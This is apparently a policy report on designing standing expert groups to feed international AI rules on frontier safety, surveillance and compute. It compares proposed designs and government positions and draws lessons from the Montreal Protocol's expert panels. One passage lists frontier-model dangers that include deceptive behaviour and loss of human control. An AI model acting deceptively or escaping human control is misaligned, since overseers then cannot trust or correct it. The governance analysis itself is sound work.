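# Standing Expert Working Groups for International AI Rules on Frontier Safety, Surveillance and Compute

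## What a standing expert working group is and what it would feed

A standing expert working group is a group of specialists on one subject whose mandate continues from one report or negotiation to the next. Governments writing international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) may want such groups because their negotiators are mostly diplomats and lawyers, who seldom know how to test an AI model, and because the rules take years to write. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, began work on the first binding international treaty on AI in 2019, and the treaty was still not in force in September 2026.

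The safety of the most capable models, surveillance and fundamental rights, and computing power each call for different specialists. An expert group's work on any of these subjects has legal effect only if a drafting body takes it up. A drafting body is a committee or conference with formal authority to write or amend the text of a treaty, code or standard. Expert groups normally lack that authority, so much of their influence depends on how governments connect them to drafting bodies.

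### Four choices in the design of a group

Whether or not an expert group is called "standing", in practice it lasts if governments keep renewing it and its staff and files survive each renewal. The UN Secretary-General convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and it finished its work with a report in 2024. One of its proposals led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The UN calls the panel a standing mechanism, in contrast to the time-bound Advisory Body, but the members' terms end in February 2029, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Assembly can also reconsider the whole arrangement at its 82nd session, in 2027. At the Council of Europe, the "ad hoc"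 committee that drafted the AI treaty had a final term of two years under the *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). The "steering" committee that replaced it also has a two-year term, under the Council's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025).

Members can be independent experts, who serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from a government or employer, or government experts, who speak for the state that sends them. The UN panel consists of independent experts, while the group now working on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 arms treaty, consists of government experts. Scientists need freedom from political influence for people to trust their findings, but governments want assessments that fit political realities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape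 Global Governance* warns that advisory bodies wither when they lose the balance between independence and political relevance.

An expert group can assess evidence or draft rules. An assessment reviews existing evidence to inform a decision without prescribing one. The General Assembly asked the UN panel for this kind of work, in a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations when it presented its first report in July 2026, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) had a drafting role. Its tasks included setting up an international negotiation and developing a legal framework, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and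 human rights (CoE process)*. An expert group could also do something in between, such as writing alternative versions of a definition and explaining which systems each would cover, without choosing one.

Finally, a group can work in the open or in confidence. The UN panel publishes its report and presents it at the Global Dialogue, the yearly UN meeting on AI governance for governments and other stakeholders. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of expert discussions, meets under the Chatham House rule, so its summaries report what people said but not who said it. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at its July 2026 meeting complained that outsiders see little of how leading AI laboratories manage risk internally. The participants suggested separating what the laboratories should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. A group on model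 safety would face this problem from the start, and would probably need to publish reports and keep some files confidential.

### From mandate to ratification

A drafting body turns a political instruction into text that states can accept. For a treaty, the usual steps are a mandate, a first draft, negotiation, adoption, and signature and ratification by each state. Codes of practice and technical standards go through similar steps but need no ratification.

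Experts can start work before there is a mandate to draft. From 2019 to 2021 an ad hoc Council of Europe committee, the CAHAI, examined whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. In 2022 a second committee, the CAI, took over with the task of producing one. Shared members such as Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting, provided some of the continuity between the two (Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

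The first draft is probably the best place for expert text, because someone has to write the definitions and a negotiator who dislikes a sentence must then argue for its removal. Much of what experts know fits in a technical annex, which holds an agreement's lists, thresholds or methods. States can often change an annex more easily than the main text, so numbers that are likely to go out of date belong there.

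In negotiation, states propose other wordings and put square brackets around whatever they have not agreed. A conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 shows how much a text can change, although the states there were negotiating only a mandate for later work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that wants a binding treaty, reports that by Thursday evening all the operative parts of a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol were in brackets. At about half past three on Saturday morning, "negotiate" became "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger verb. The convention under which they met has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Experts could not have settled that dispute, because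 it was about what states were willing to promise. Expert text helps at this stage when states disagree about facts, such as whether a proposed definition would also cover ordinary office software, or whether anyone can carry out a test that the draft requires.

Experts have little to do at the adoption stage, which fixes the wording. The CAI finished its draft on 15 March 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopted it on 17 May, and the treaty opened for signature on 5 September, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

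By signing, a state shows support and becomes obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but only ratification makes it a full party. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of why the treaty has stalled, it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures by September 2026 and one party, the European Union, which ratified in May.

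Experts can still contribute text after a treaty is adopted. The CAI also wrote a non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems, to help states apply the treaty. Once enough states have ratified, a Conference of the Parties will start to interpret the text and oversee its application, and it will have technical questions too. Seven years passed between the start of the CAHAI's work and the EU's ratification. Over a span that long, a standing group has the practical advantage of keeping specialists available after the drafting ends, when states come to apply the text.

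### The three subjects

Frontier safety covers the dangers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at a given time, and the tests and safeguards against those dangers. The dangers include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceptive behaviour and loss of human control. The UN panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. A drafter would need help deciding what a developer must show before releasing a model and which test result should delay the release. The answer will not hold for long, because the software tasks that AI agents can handle are doubling roughly every four to seven months, by the panel's estimate. At that pace, they would grow by a factor of roughly 11 to 64 during a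 two-year negotiation.

Surveillance rules cover the use of AI to identify, follow or sort people, whether by police, border guards or companies. The hardest case is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by matching their face, gait or voice against a database. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) notes that the EU's AI Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, but lets police use biometric identification for a narrow list of crimes. Anyone drafting such an exception has to settle which crimes it covers, who authorises each use and how many errors are tolerable. Lawyers need engineers' help with this because error rates can be misleading. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand produces about 50 false alarms in a crowd of 50,000. But engineers have no special authority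 on when an intrusion is justified, so they cannot draft the rules alone. States' starting positions also differ more on surveillance than on the other subjects. Klein and Patrick contrast the EU's approach to digital policy, which starts from individual rights, with China's, which rests on state control and extensive surveillance.

Compute is the computing power, and the chips that supply it, used to train and run AI models. Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Some rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The drafter must set the threshold, say whether later rounds of training count towards it, and decide on verification, meaning agreed technical checks on whether a party keeps its commitments. Compute attracts rule-makers partly because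 so few countries have much of it. By the UN panel's figures, the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. This concentration is also why many other governments care more about access than about limits. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) raises the concern that efforts to spread AI with private money will deepen dependence on the companies that already dominate. A compute group would get questions about both access and limits, and its membership would have to reflect that.

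### The bodies that exist

Six bodies or families of bodies already do part of this work:

- The UN panel assesses evidence on non-military AI and may form working groups as it needs them.
- The Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, brings governments and others together for up to two days a year to discuss AI governance, and it has no power to regulate.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, links government institutes that test advanced models.
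- The Council of Europe's Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies replaced the CAI in January 2026 and acts as custodian of the AI treaty, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.
- The EU's scientific panel of independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and can alert it to systemic risks.
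- The expert groups of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) advise its mostly wealthy member states on matters such as AI risks and incidents.

Two newer bodies date from July 2026. The AI for Good Global Commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and government and company executives, and its priority is access for people who are still offline. The World AI Cooperation Organization is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organization's purpose in general terms as international cooperation and global governance, and doesn't mention expert groups or a power to draft binding rules. Some participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI thought the organization was more about optics than clear commitments.

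None of these bodies has all three groups. The UN panel comes closest in scope. Its first report covers seven domains, one of which includes human rights and democracy, but none is devoted to compute.

No global body has a mandate to draft binding rules on civilian AI. The closest process is military. Governmental experts on autonomous weapons have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The closest civilian process is even further from producing binding rules. Before the second Global Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, its co-chairs must consult governments to seek "common understandings" on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These will feed into a review of UN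 digital policy that September.

Many analysts doubt that a single global rule-maker will appear, or that one should. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature and prefer many overlapping forums that can adjust quickly. Klein and Patrick expect something similar because they think treaties will be out of reach for many AI issues in the short and medium term, but they acknowledge more openly that this would lead to gaps, duplicated work and governments choosing whichever forum suits them. If they are right, a standing group would have to supply the same definition or test method to a treaty committee in Strasbourg, standards bodies and UN consultations, which have different members and calendars and would not be obliged to use it.

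## Proposed designs and the positions of governments

The designers of an expert group have to decide how much control to give governments. A drafting body will use expert advice only if specialists find it credible, it answers a question the negotiators have, and governments consider the process behind it legitimate. States are more likely to accept findings when they have approved the experts or voted on the report. But outsiders may then suspect that diplomats softened the findings, which makes the advice less credible.

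Four proposals are detailed enough to show how this could be done. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess advanced AI somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the climate. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the think tank IAPS, suggested a formal structure for the Network, which then had ten members and no set decision-making procedure. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written at Oxford, proposed a redesign of the UN panel while governments were still negotiating it. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), written at New York University, proposed a "roadmap" with annexes for states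 to negotiate.

| Design | Who appoints the experts | Who decides | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: Commission on Frontier AI | Left open; states would nominate them if the Commission copied the IPCC | Main bodies with members from all regions; scientists predominate in working groups | Assessments for policymakers and the public |
| Adan and colleagues: tiered Network | Members join working groups according to their expertise | Core members vote | Shared methods for the members; technical input to standards bodies and the UN |
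| Morse and colleagues: council, committee and four groups | A UN office proposes the committee and 40 states approve it; the committee appoints the groups | The 40 states, by two-thirds if they cannot agree | A yearly report, timed for the Global Dialogue |
| Camelli and de Mooij: roadmap with six annexes | No new appointments; the UN panel supplies the science | States negotiate the text | The UN General Assembly |

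### How much control states would have

Morse and colleagues define governments' powers most precisely. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an AI Advisory Council for three-year terms, perhaps with three or four seats reserved for each region and, by custom, places for the leading AI countries. The UN's digital office would screen candidates for an expert committee of 15 to 20 people, excluding anyone who works for a government or company or earns substantial consultancy fees from one. Former employees could apply. Once the council approved the list, the committee would appoint four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each, on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development. Including the committee, there would be 75 to 100 experts, at least about twice as many as on the UN panel.

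The committee would write the yearly report by consensus. Any state on the council could then add a footnote of dissent, or two-thirds of the council could change the wording. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could protect the experts' text. But approving the report also takes two-thirds, so 14 states could prevent approval. Morse and colleagues treat the experts' text as the default, though they leave open what happens to a report that gets fewer than 27 votes. They chose voting over the IPCC's consensus rule because a yearly report leaves little time for bargaining.

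The working groups would have more freedom than the committee. They would meet every two weeks and, without a council vote, publish half-yearly reports and special reports on urgent topics. The group on capabilities and risks would also try to agree on a definition of risk and propose thresholds for evaluating it. A treaty committee could therefore take a definition from a working group's report before any diplomat had amended it. This may be the most useful feature of the Oxford design for people who draft rules, although the half-yearly reports are presented mainly as material for the yearly one.

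Governments did not adopt the council of states. The Secretary-General recommends the UN panel's members, the General Assembly votes on them, and the members write the report themselves.

Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers with national interests. They worried that AI research gave experts less protection than climate research did. The IPCC assessment they cite had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, so a government that disliked a finding had to dispute a large body of research. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and they suggested that the Commission first write a conceptual framework and hold workshops to attract more. If legitimacy mattered most, they would let states approve key documents line by line, provided that every change agreed with the underlying scientific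 report. Even so, they doubted that a Commission with broad political representation could reach a meaningful consensus.

Adan and colleagues, writing for IAPS, proposed rules for who takes part in the Network but said little about who edits the text. Core members would be countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything that the Network shares. Associate members, whose AI safety work is at an early stage, would join working groups without a vote, and observers such as companies and universities would contribute to particular groups. A small secretariat would combine permanent staff from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, with one to three rotating members. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, because the information is sensitive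 and the Network cannot make companies comply. They would also keep the experts from addressing how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence. A group could tell negotiators how often a test misses a dangerous capability, and the negotiators would decide whether that was good enough.

Camelli and de Mooij come closest to connecting experts with treaty-style drafting. In their 24-month process, states would spend the first six months agreeing on the six annexes, which include a framework for evaluating frontier models and another for access to AI infrastructure. For the next year, the UN panel would supply technical briefs on safety thresholds, evaluation protocols and fair access to compute. In the last six months, states would turn a first draft into a negotiated text and send it to the General Assembly. Camelli and de Mooij see the annexes, at least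 in their first version, as frameworks rather than binding obligations.

This plan depends on the Global Dialogue and the UN panel doing things that neither has agreed to do. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that governments do not negotiate at the Global Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel's planned briefs cover the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The panel also refuses to make recommendations, and a brief on thresholds would make that difficult, because it is hard to discuss where a legal duty should begin without seeming to favour a number.

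Some proposals would give experts much more than an advisory role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits of any model above a compute threshold and could pause its development. A group with that power would be a regulator, and governments would have far stronger reasons to control its membership.

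Surveillance gets the least attention in these designs. In the Oxford design, privacy is one of many topics for the impacts group. Camelli and de Mooij would cover police use of AI, if at all, in an annex on AI in public administration. Adan and colleagues mention human rights mainly as a subject on which the Network's core members might not want to engage with China.

### Permanent or temporary groups

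Much of the case for a permanent group is that it would retain experience from one report to the next. Morse and colleagues expected some experts to leave after a short period because of the workload, so they wanted each working group to have an institution as vice-chair. Their example was the UK's AI safety institute, which had organised the first *International AI Safety Report* and could apply that experience to the next one. But the example also supports the case against a permanent group. If an institute's staff hold the experience, governments could appoint new experts for every report and lose little, as long as the staff stayed.

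Speed is a better argument for standing groups, at least when the rules contain technical numbers. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Whichever number states choose will need revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. One proposal has states meet in Geneva at least once a year for this purpose, and two researchers cited in the review suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. Governments could not set up a new group for each revision. Members of the UN panel took office on 12 February 2026, five and a half months after the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025.

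A permanent body can be slow too, especially if many governments have to agree on what it publishes. Ho and colleagues thought the pace of AI development might require scientific panels with less formal structure and less political authority.

Morse and colleagues expect companies to share more about capabilities and risks if they meet the experts regularly. But experts who deal with the same company staff for years may also adopt the companies' view of problems, and Adan and colleagues note that critics already consider safety institutes too close to the industry. Both teams suggest safeguards. The Oxford design allows at most three members with ties to industry or civil society in each working group. The IAPS proposal would include companies only where their expertise is most needed and exclude them from discussions about the Network's priorities. A temporary group would not necessarily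 be less exposed to industry influence, because without its own files and test tools it would probably depend more on what companies chose to show it.

A mandate can also outlast its usefulness. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A group with a fixed list of dangerous capabilities could therefore spend years studying the wrong ones. To avoid this, Adan and colleagues would combine standing groups, for work such as monitoring incidents, with project groups that end once they produce a particular test or guide. Project groups would also let the Network try cooperating with Chinese institutions or companies, since any problems would end with the project.

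The UN has the opposite problem: its expert panel may outlast the meeting it reports to. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI pointed out that the panel has a three-year remit, while the Global Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

The case for permanence seems strong for the staff, the records and the methods that need frequent revision. It is weaker for the experts, who could rotate on fixed terms without much loss, and it does not justify keeping every topic open forever.

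### What governments have said and done

Most governments accept an international expert body on AI in principle, but they want different things from it. The resolution that created the UN panel and the Global Dialogue passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

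The 117 votes in favour were a large majority of those cast, but they came from about 61 per cent of the 193 member states, because 72 did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. Still, almost no other state joined the United States in opposing the panel. Newsday reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states take part on an equal footing regardless of their technological capacity. This is probably a large part of its appeal to countries with few AI specialists of their own.

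On 19 June 2026 the panel's co-chairs answered questions from member states. The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries, and China jointly asked what the panel would recommend on access to technology and infrastructure, how countries could finance that access, and how to deal with barriers such as intellectual property. They also asked how the panel's work would feed into UN negotiations. The EU focused more on procedure, asking how the panel would manage members' ties to technology companies and settle scientific disagreements, and whether it could issue quick assessments between yearly reports. The machine-generated record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) shows no American speaker.

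G77 members disagreed on whether experts should recommend anything. In a joint statement, the group asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China said it hoped for practical ones. India endorsed the joint statement, then warned in its own speech against "policy prescription" and asked the panel to keep strictly to its mandate. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2023 Commission proposal, agreed with India. A standing group that supplied options for treaty text would face this disagreement. Even if it offered several versions of a clause, some governments would want it to choose one, and others would object to it drafting anything.

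Written consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 submissions, revealed another division. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only type of respondent to rank capacity-building first, while most other types ranked safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. The questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) answered as an organisation, let respondents pick at most four broad themes. The ranking therefore shows what respondents considered most urgent, and a government that put capacity-building first may well have picked safety too. The themes were too broad to show how many governments wanted work on compute or surveillance specifically.

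Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in July, along with more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found convergence, including the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, and the protection of human rights, particularly children's. This is agreement on which issues matter, so a drafting body would still have nearly all its work to do.

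#### The United States, China and Britain

A White House adviser represented the United States in Geneva and spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States has put more effort into arrangements it leads. Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, and 34 other countries joined it there in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The government also tests models at home. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. American objections to a UN role in AI therefore don't extend to technical testing or to working with other countries.

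China supports a leading role for the UN while building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and its 29 founding members signed the agreement a year later. China's account of the signing mentions no expert groups, so there is no sign yet that the organization would produce technical text for a treaty. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation. Its eight areas include computing and security governance, which would need specialists whether or not the organization sets up a formal committee for them.

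On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Compact could give a frontier safety group a purpose and a deadline, because someone would have to define what counts as an incident and what an independent check must include. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but their membership doesn't mean that either would sign.

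### Who would join each group

A frontier safety group needs people who can test the leading models, most of which come from the United States and China. American evaluators are more likely to take part through the Network, which the United States helped found, than through a UN body that their government opposes. China was not among the Network's first ten members. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting Chinese institutions as observers, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Later, in July 2026, the Academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. A shared project on test methods would be a modest first step.

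Such a group would also have reason to include evaluators from countries without large AI companies. At the June briefing, Uganda said developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems, and Britain favoured capacity-building in evaluation methods and shared tools "rather than infrastructure alone". Training these evaluators would serve both the governments that ranked capacity-building first and the respondents who ranked safety first.

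European states are the most obvious members of a group on surveillance and rights. The EU asked the UN panel for a brief on human rights due diligence, and Poland spoke about protecting privacy and personal data. The Arab Group also endorsed privacy and human rights, but it wanted AI rules to respect each state's cultural and societal values and its sovereign right to set national policy. If government experts brought these positions to the group, every discussion of police cameras could become a dispute about sovereignty. Independent experts would have more room to agree on error rates and safeguards, and the Council of Europe would be an easier place to start than the UN. The American delegate opposed the panel but also named human rights as one of the UN's core missions, so the US position is less clear than that opposition suggests.

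A compute group would attract the most varied membership. Developing countries have a strong interest in access, since more than 150 countries have none of the world's most powerful AI data centres, according to figures from the UN's telecommunications agency cited by Camelli and de Mooij. Russia complained in June that a small group of states holds most of the infrastructure, and China warned against an "AI iron curtain". The United States and its partners are more concerned with secure supply chains. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles of Pax Silica but is not a UN member, so a UN group would need another way to consult its engineers. Membership would depend largely on the mandate, because many developing countries would see little reason to send specialists to a group that dealt only with thresholds and verification, while the United States would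 see little reason to join if the group covered only access.

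## How standing expert groups shape rules in other treaty systems

For decades, governments have relied on permanent expert bodies to help write international rules on the ozone layer, nuclear safety and food, and to assess climate research. These bodies differ mainly in what happens after the experts finish their work. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, governments can turn expert advice into a binding decision within a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, usually take longer, and their standards bind states mostly through other laws. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the model for several of the AI proposals, assesses climate research and produces almost nothing that functions as a rule. In all four systems, the experts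 only prepare the legal decisions that governments make.

| System | Who appoints the experts | Form of the output | Legal step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | The parties, from national nominations | Answers to the parties' questions | A decision of the parties, or an "adjustment" that binds them all | Under a year for an exemption; at least 14 months for the 2007 adjustment, including notice |
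| IAEA | Member states nominate the committees; the Director General appoints the commission above them | Safety requirements and guides | The Board of Governors approves requirements; states put them into national law | Usually several years |
| Codex | The UN's food and health agencies | Safe intake levels and proposed limits | A commission of governments adopts a standard, which trade law uses as a benchmark | Eight years in one disputed case |
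| IPCC | An elected bureau selects authors from nominations | Assessment reports with a summary approved by governments | None | Six to seven years per cycle |

### Questions and answers under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol must review its controls against current evidence at least every four years, and they must convene expert panels to supply that evidence. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), established in 1990, handles technical and economic questions. It has about 20 members, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, and five committees of about 20 specialists each work under it on subjects such as refrigeration and fire suppression. The parties aim to fill about half the places with experts from developing countries. Governments nominate candidates for the panel, and the yearly Meeting of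 the Parties appoints members for renewable terms of up to four years.

Governments choose the members but cannot instruct them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bars current representatives of parties from membership and requires all members to serve in a personal capacity. Members meet without observers and write their reports by consensus, recording minority views. Governments do not edit the reports. The panel forwards each committee's report to the parties with any comments of its own, but it may correct only errors that the committee's chairs agree on.

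TEAP is not allowed to recommend policy, but it gives technical recommendations when the parties ask for them. For example, it can advise how much of a chemical a certain crop needs this year without judging whether the ban on that chemical is wise. The UN panel on AI has so far not made this distinction and declines to recommend anything. TEAP also sets up temporary groups for short tasks, which need the parties' approval to last longer than a year. Adan and colleagues proposed a similar mix of standing and project groups for the Network.

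#### Twenty-one years of methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored goods. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 1 January 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. A use qualifies only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative exists.

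A government that wants an exemption must apply by 24 January. TEAP's methyl bromide committee publishes a first recommendation around May, and governments discuss it in June or July. The committee then revises its advice using any further information from the applicant, and the Meeting of the Parties decides at the end of the year. Farmers can wait much longer for an answer. The EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says each round in the United States took up to three years because the government collected applications from users first and had to issue a domestic rule afterwards.

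For 2005, countries submitted more than 140 nominations for a total of 18,700 tonnes. The only nomination for 2025 was Canada's request for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records that the parties granted the request and that Canada pledged not to apply for 2026. No country applied in 2026.

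Exemptions therefore continued for 21 years after the deadline, though most of the reduction came early. By 2014 the exempted amount was 484 tonnes, about 3 per cent of the amount for 2005. The committee recommended less than countries requested where it thought alternatives were available, and from 2008 to 2013 the parties exempted between 80 and 88 per cent of the requested tonnage each year. It is harder to tell how much of the decline the committee caused, because alternatives improved during the same years and TEAP warns that some users may have been drawing on old stocks instead of switching.

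In the first round, the parties met in Nairobi in November 2003 but could not agree on exemptions for 2005, so they had to hold the first extraordinary meeting in the Protocol's history the following March. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) blames the deadlock on the United States and the European Community. The Americans wanted exemptions lasting several years and argued that farmers had no affordable alternatives, while the Europeans wanted yearly reviews and shrinking amounts. There were rumours that the United States might leave the treaty.

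The parties settled on exemptions of 13,256 tonnes for 11 developed countries, for 2005 only. They capped new production at 30 per cent of each country's 1991 level, so countries needing more had to use their stockpiles. The production limits add up to 12,153 tonnes, of which the United States received 63 per cent. Later additions raised the total exemptions to about 16,000 tonnes.

The expert committee had contributed to the trouble. When it could not verify a country's information, it gave the applicant the "benefit of the doubt", and many delegates objected. Others thought the committee needed more money and support to depend less on what applicants told it. Its role in the meeting room also caused confusion. When Californian strawberry growers asked for a change to their allocation, it seemed to agree in front of the delegates, but two days later it said they had misunderstood. Spain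 got an addition that the committee had not recommended.

The parties responded by appointing 24 governments, half of them from developing countries, to review how the committee worked. But in November 2004 the parties again failed to finish the exemptions, this time for 2006, and scheduled a second extraordinary meeting, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

The procedure that came out of these disputes ties the committee closely to criteria set by the parties. It must sort requests into "recommended", "not recommended" and "unable to assess", so a lack of information no longer has to count in the applicant's favour. The parties must also approve any change the committee proposes to its standard assumptions, such as the normal dose of gas for a field, in the year before the change applies. This makes the advice predictable, but a new finding can take a year to affect it.

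#### What the parties did not ask

The exemption procedure covers only controlled uses, which exclude fumigation for quarantine and before shipment, for example to stop beetles travelling in exported logs. Countries reported about 8,000 tonnes of this use in 2024, roughly 2,800 times Canada's exemption for 2025, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026). The United States is the only country to classify the treatment of nursery soil as quarantine use. Other countries counted it as a controlled use and phased it out.

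In 2026 the experts suggested that the parties consider limiting the exemption to quarantine, since several alternatives to methyl bromide work at least as well before shipment. They also reported that the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling, and that studies from China have found unexplained emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. But only the parties can change the exemption. An AI treaty that exempted all military or national security uses could create a similar problem, with its experts carefully reviewing a few small cases while most of the activity took place outside their remit.

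### Tightening controls without ratification

The parties can use an adjustment to tighten controls on a chemical the treaty already lists. The proposal must come at least six months before a meeting, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the rule published by the Ozone Secretariat allows two-thirds of those voting to adopt it, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them.

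In September 2007 the parties used this power in *Decision XIX/6* (Ozone Secretariat) to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals used mainly in cooling and insulating foam. Under the old schedule, developing countries had to freeze their use by 2016 and end it by 2040, with no cuts required in between. According to EFCTC, a European industry body, the new schedule brought the freeze forward to 2013 and added cuts of 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020, 67.5 per cent by 2025 and 97.5 per cent by 2030. IISD (2008) reported that the new schedule became binding on all parties on 14 May 2008, just under eight months after the meeting.

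TEAP had analysed how much of these chemicals countries were using and which technologies could replace them, and the parties thanked it in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/8*. But the pressure to act came from rising production in developing countries, which observers linked to a UN climate scheme that had accidentally made it profitable. The experts' analysis was ready when governments wanted it, which is a good argument for a standing group even if its reports do not persuade anyone by themselves.

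An amendment to the Montreal Protocol, unlike an adjustment, binds only the countries that ratify it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 171 of the Protocol's 186 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment by March 2004, 159 the 1992 amendment, 113 the 1997 amendment and only 66 the 1999 amendment. The newest amendment therefore bound about a third of the parties more than four years after its adoption.

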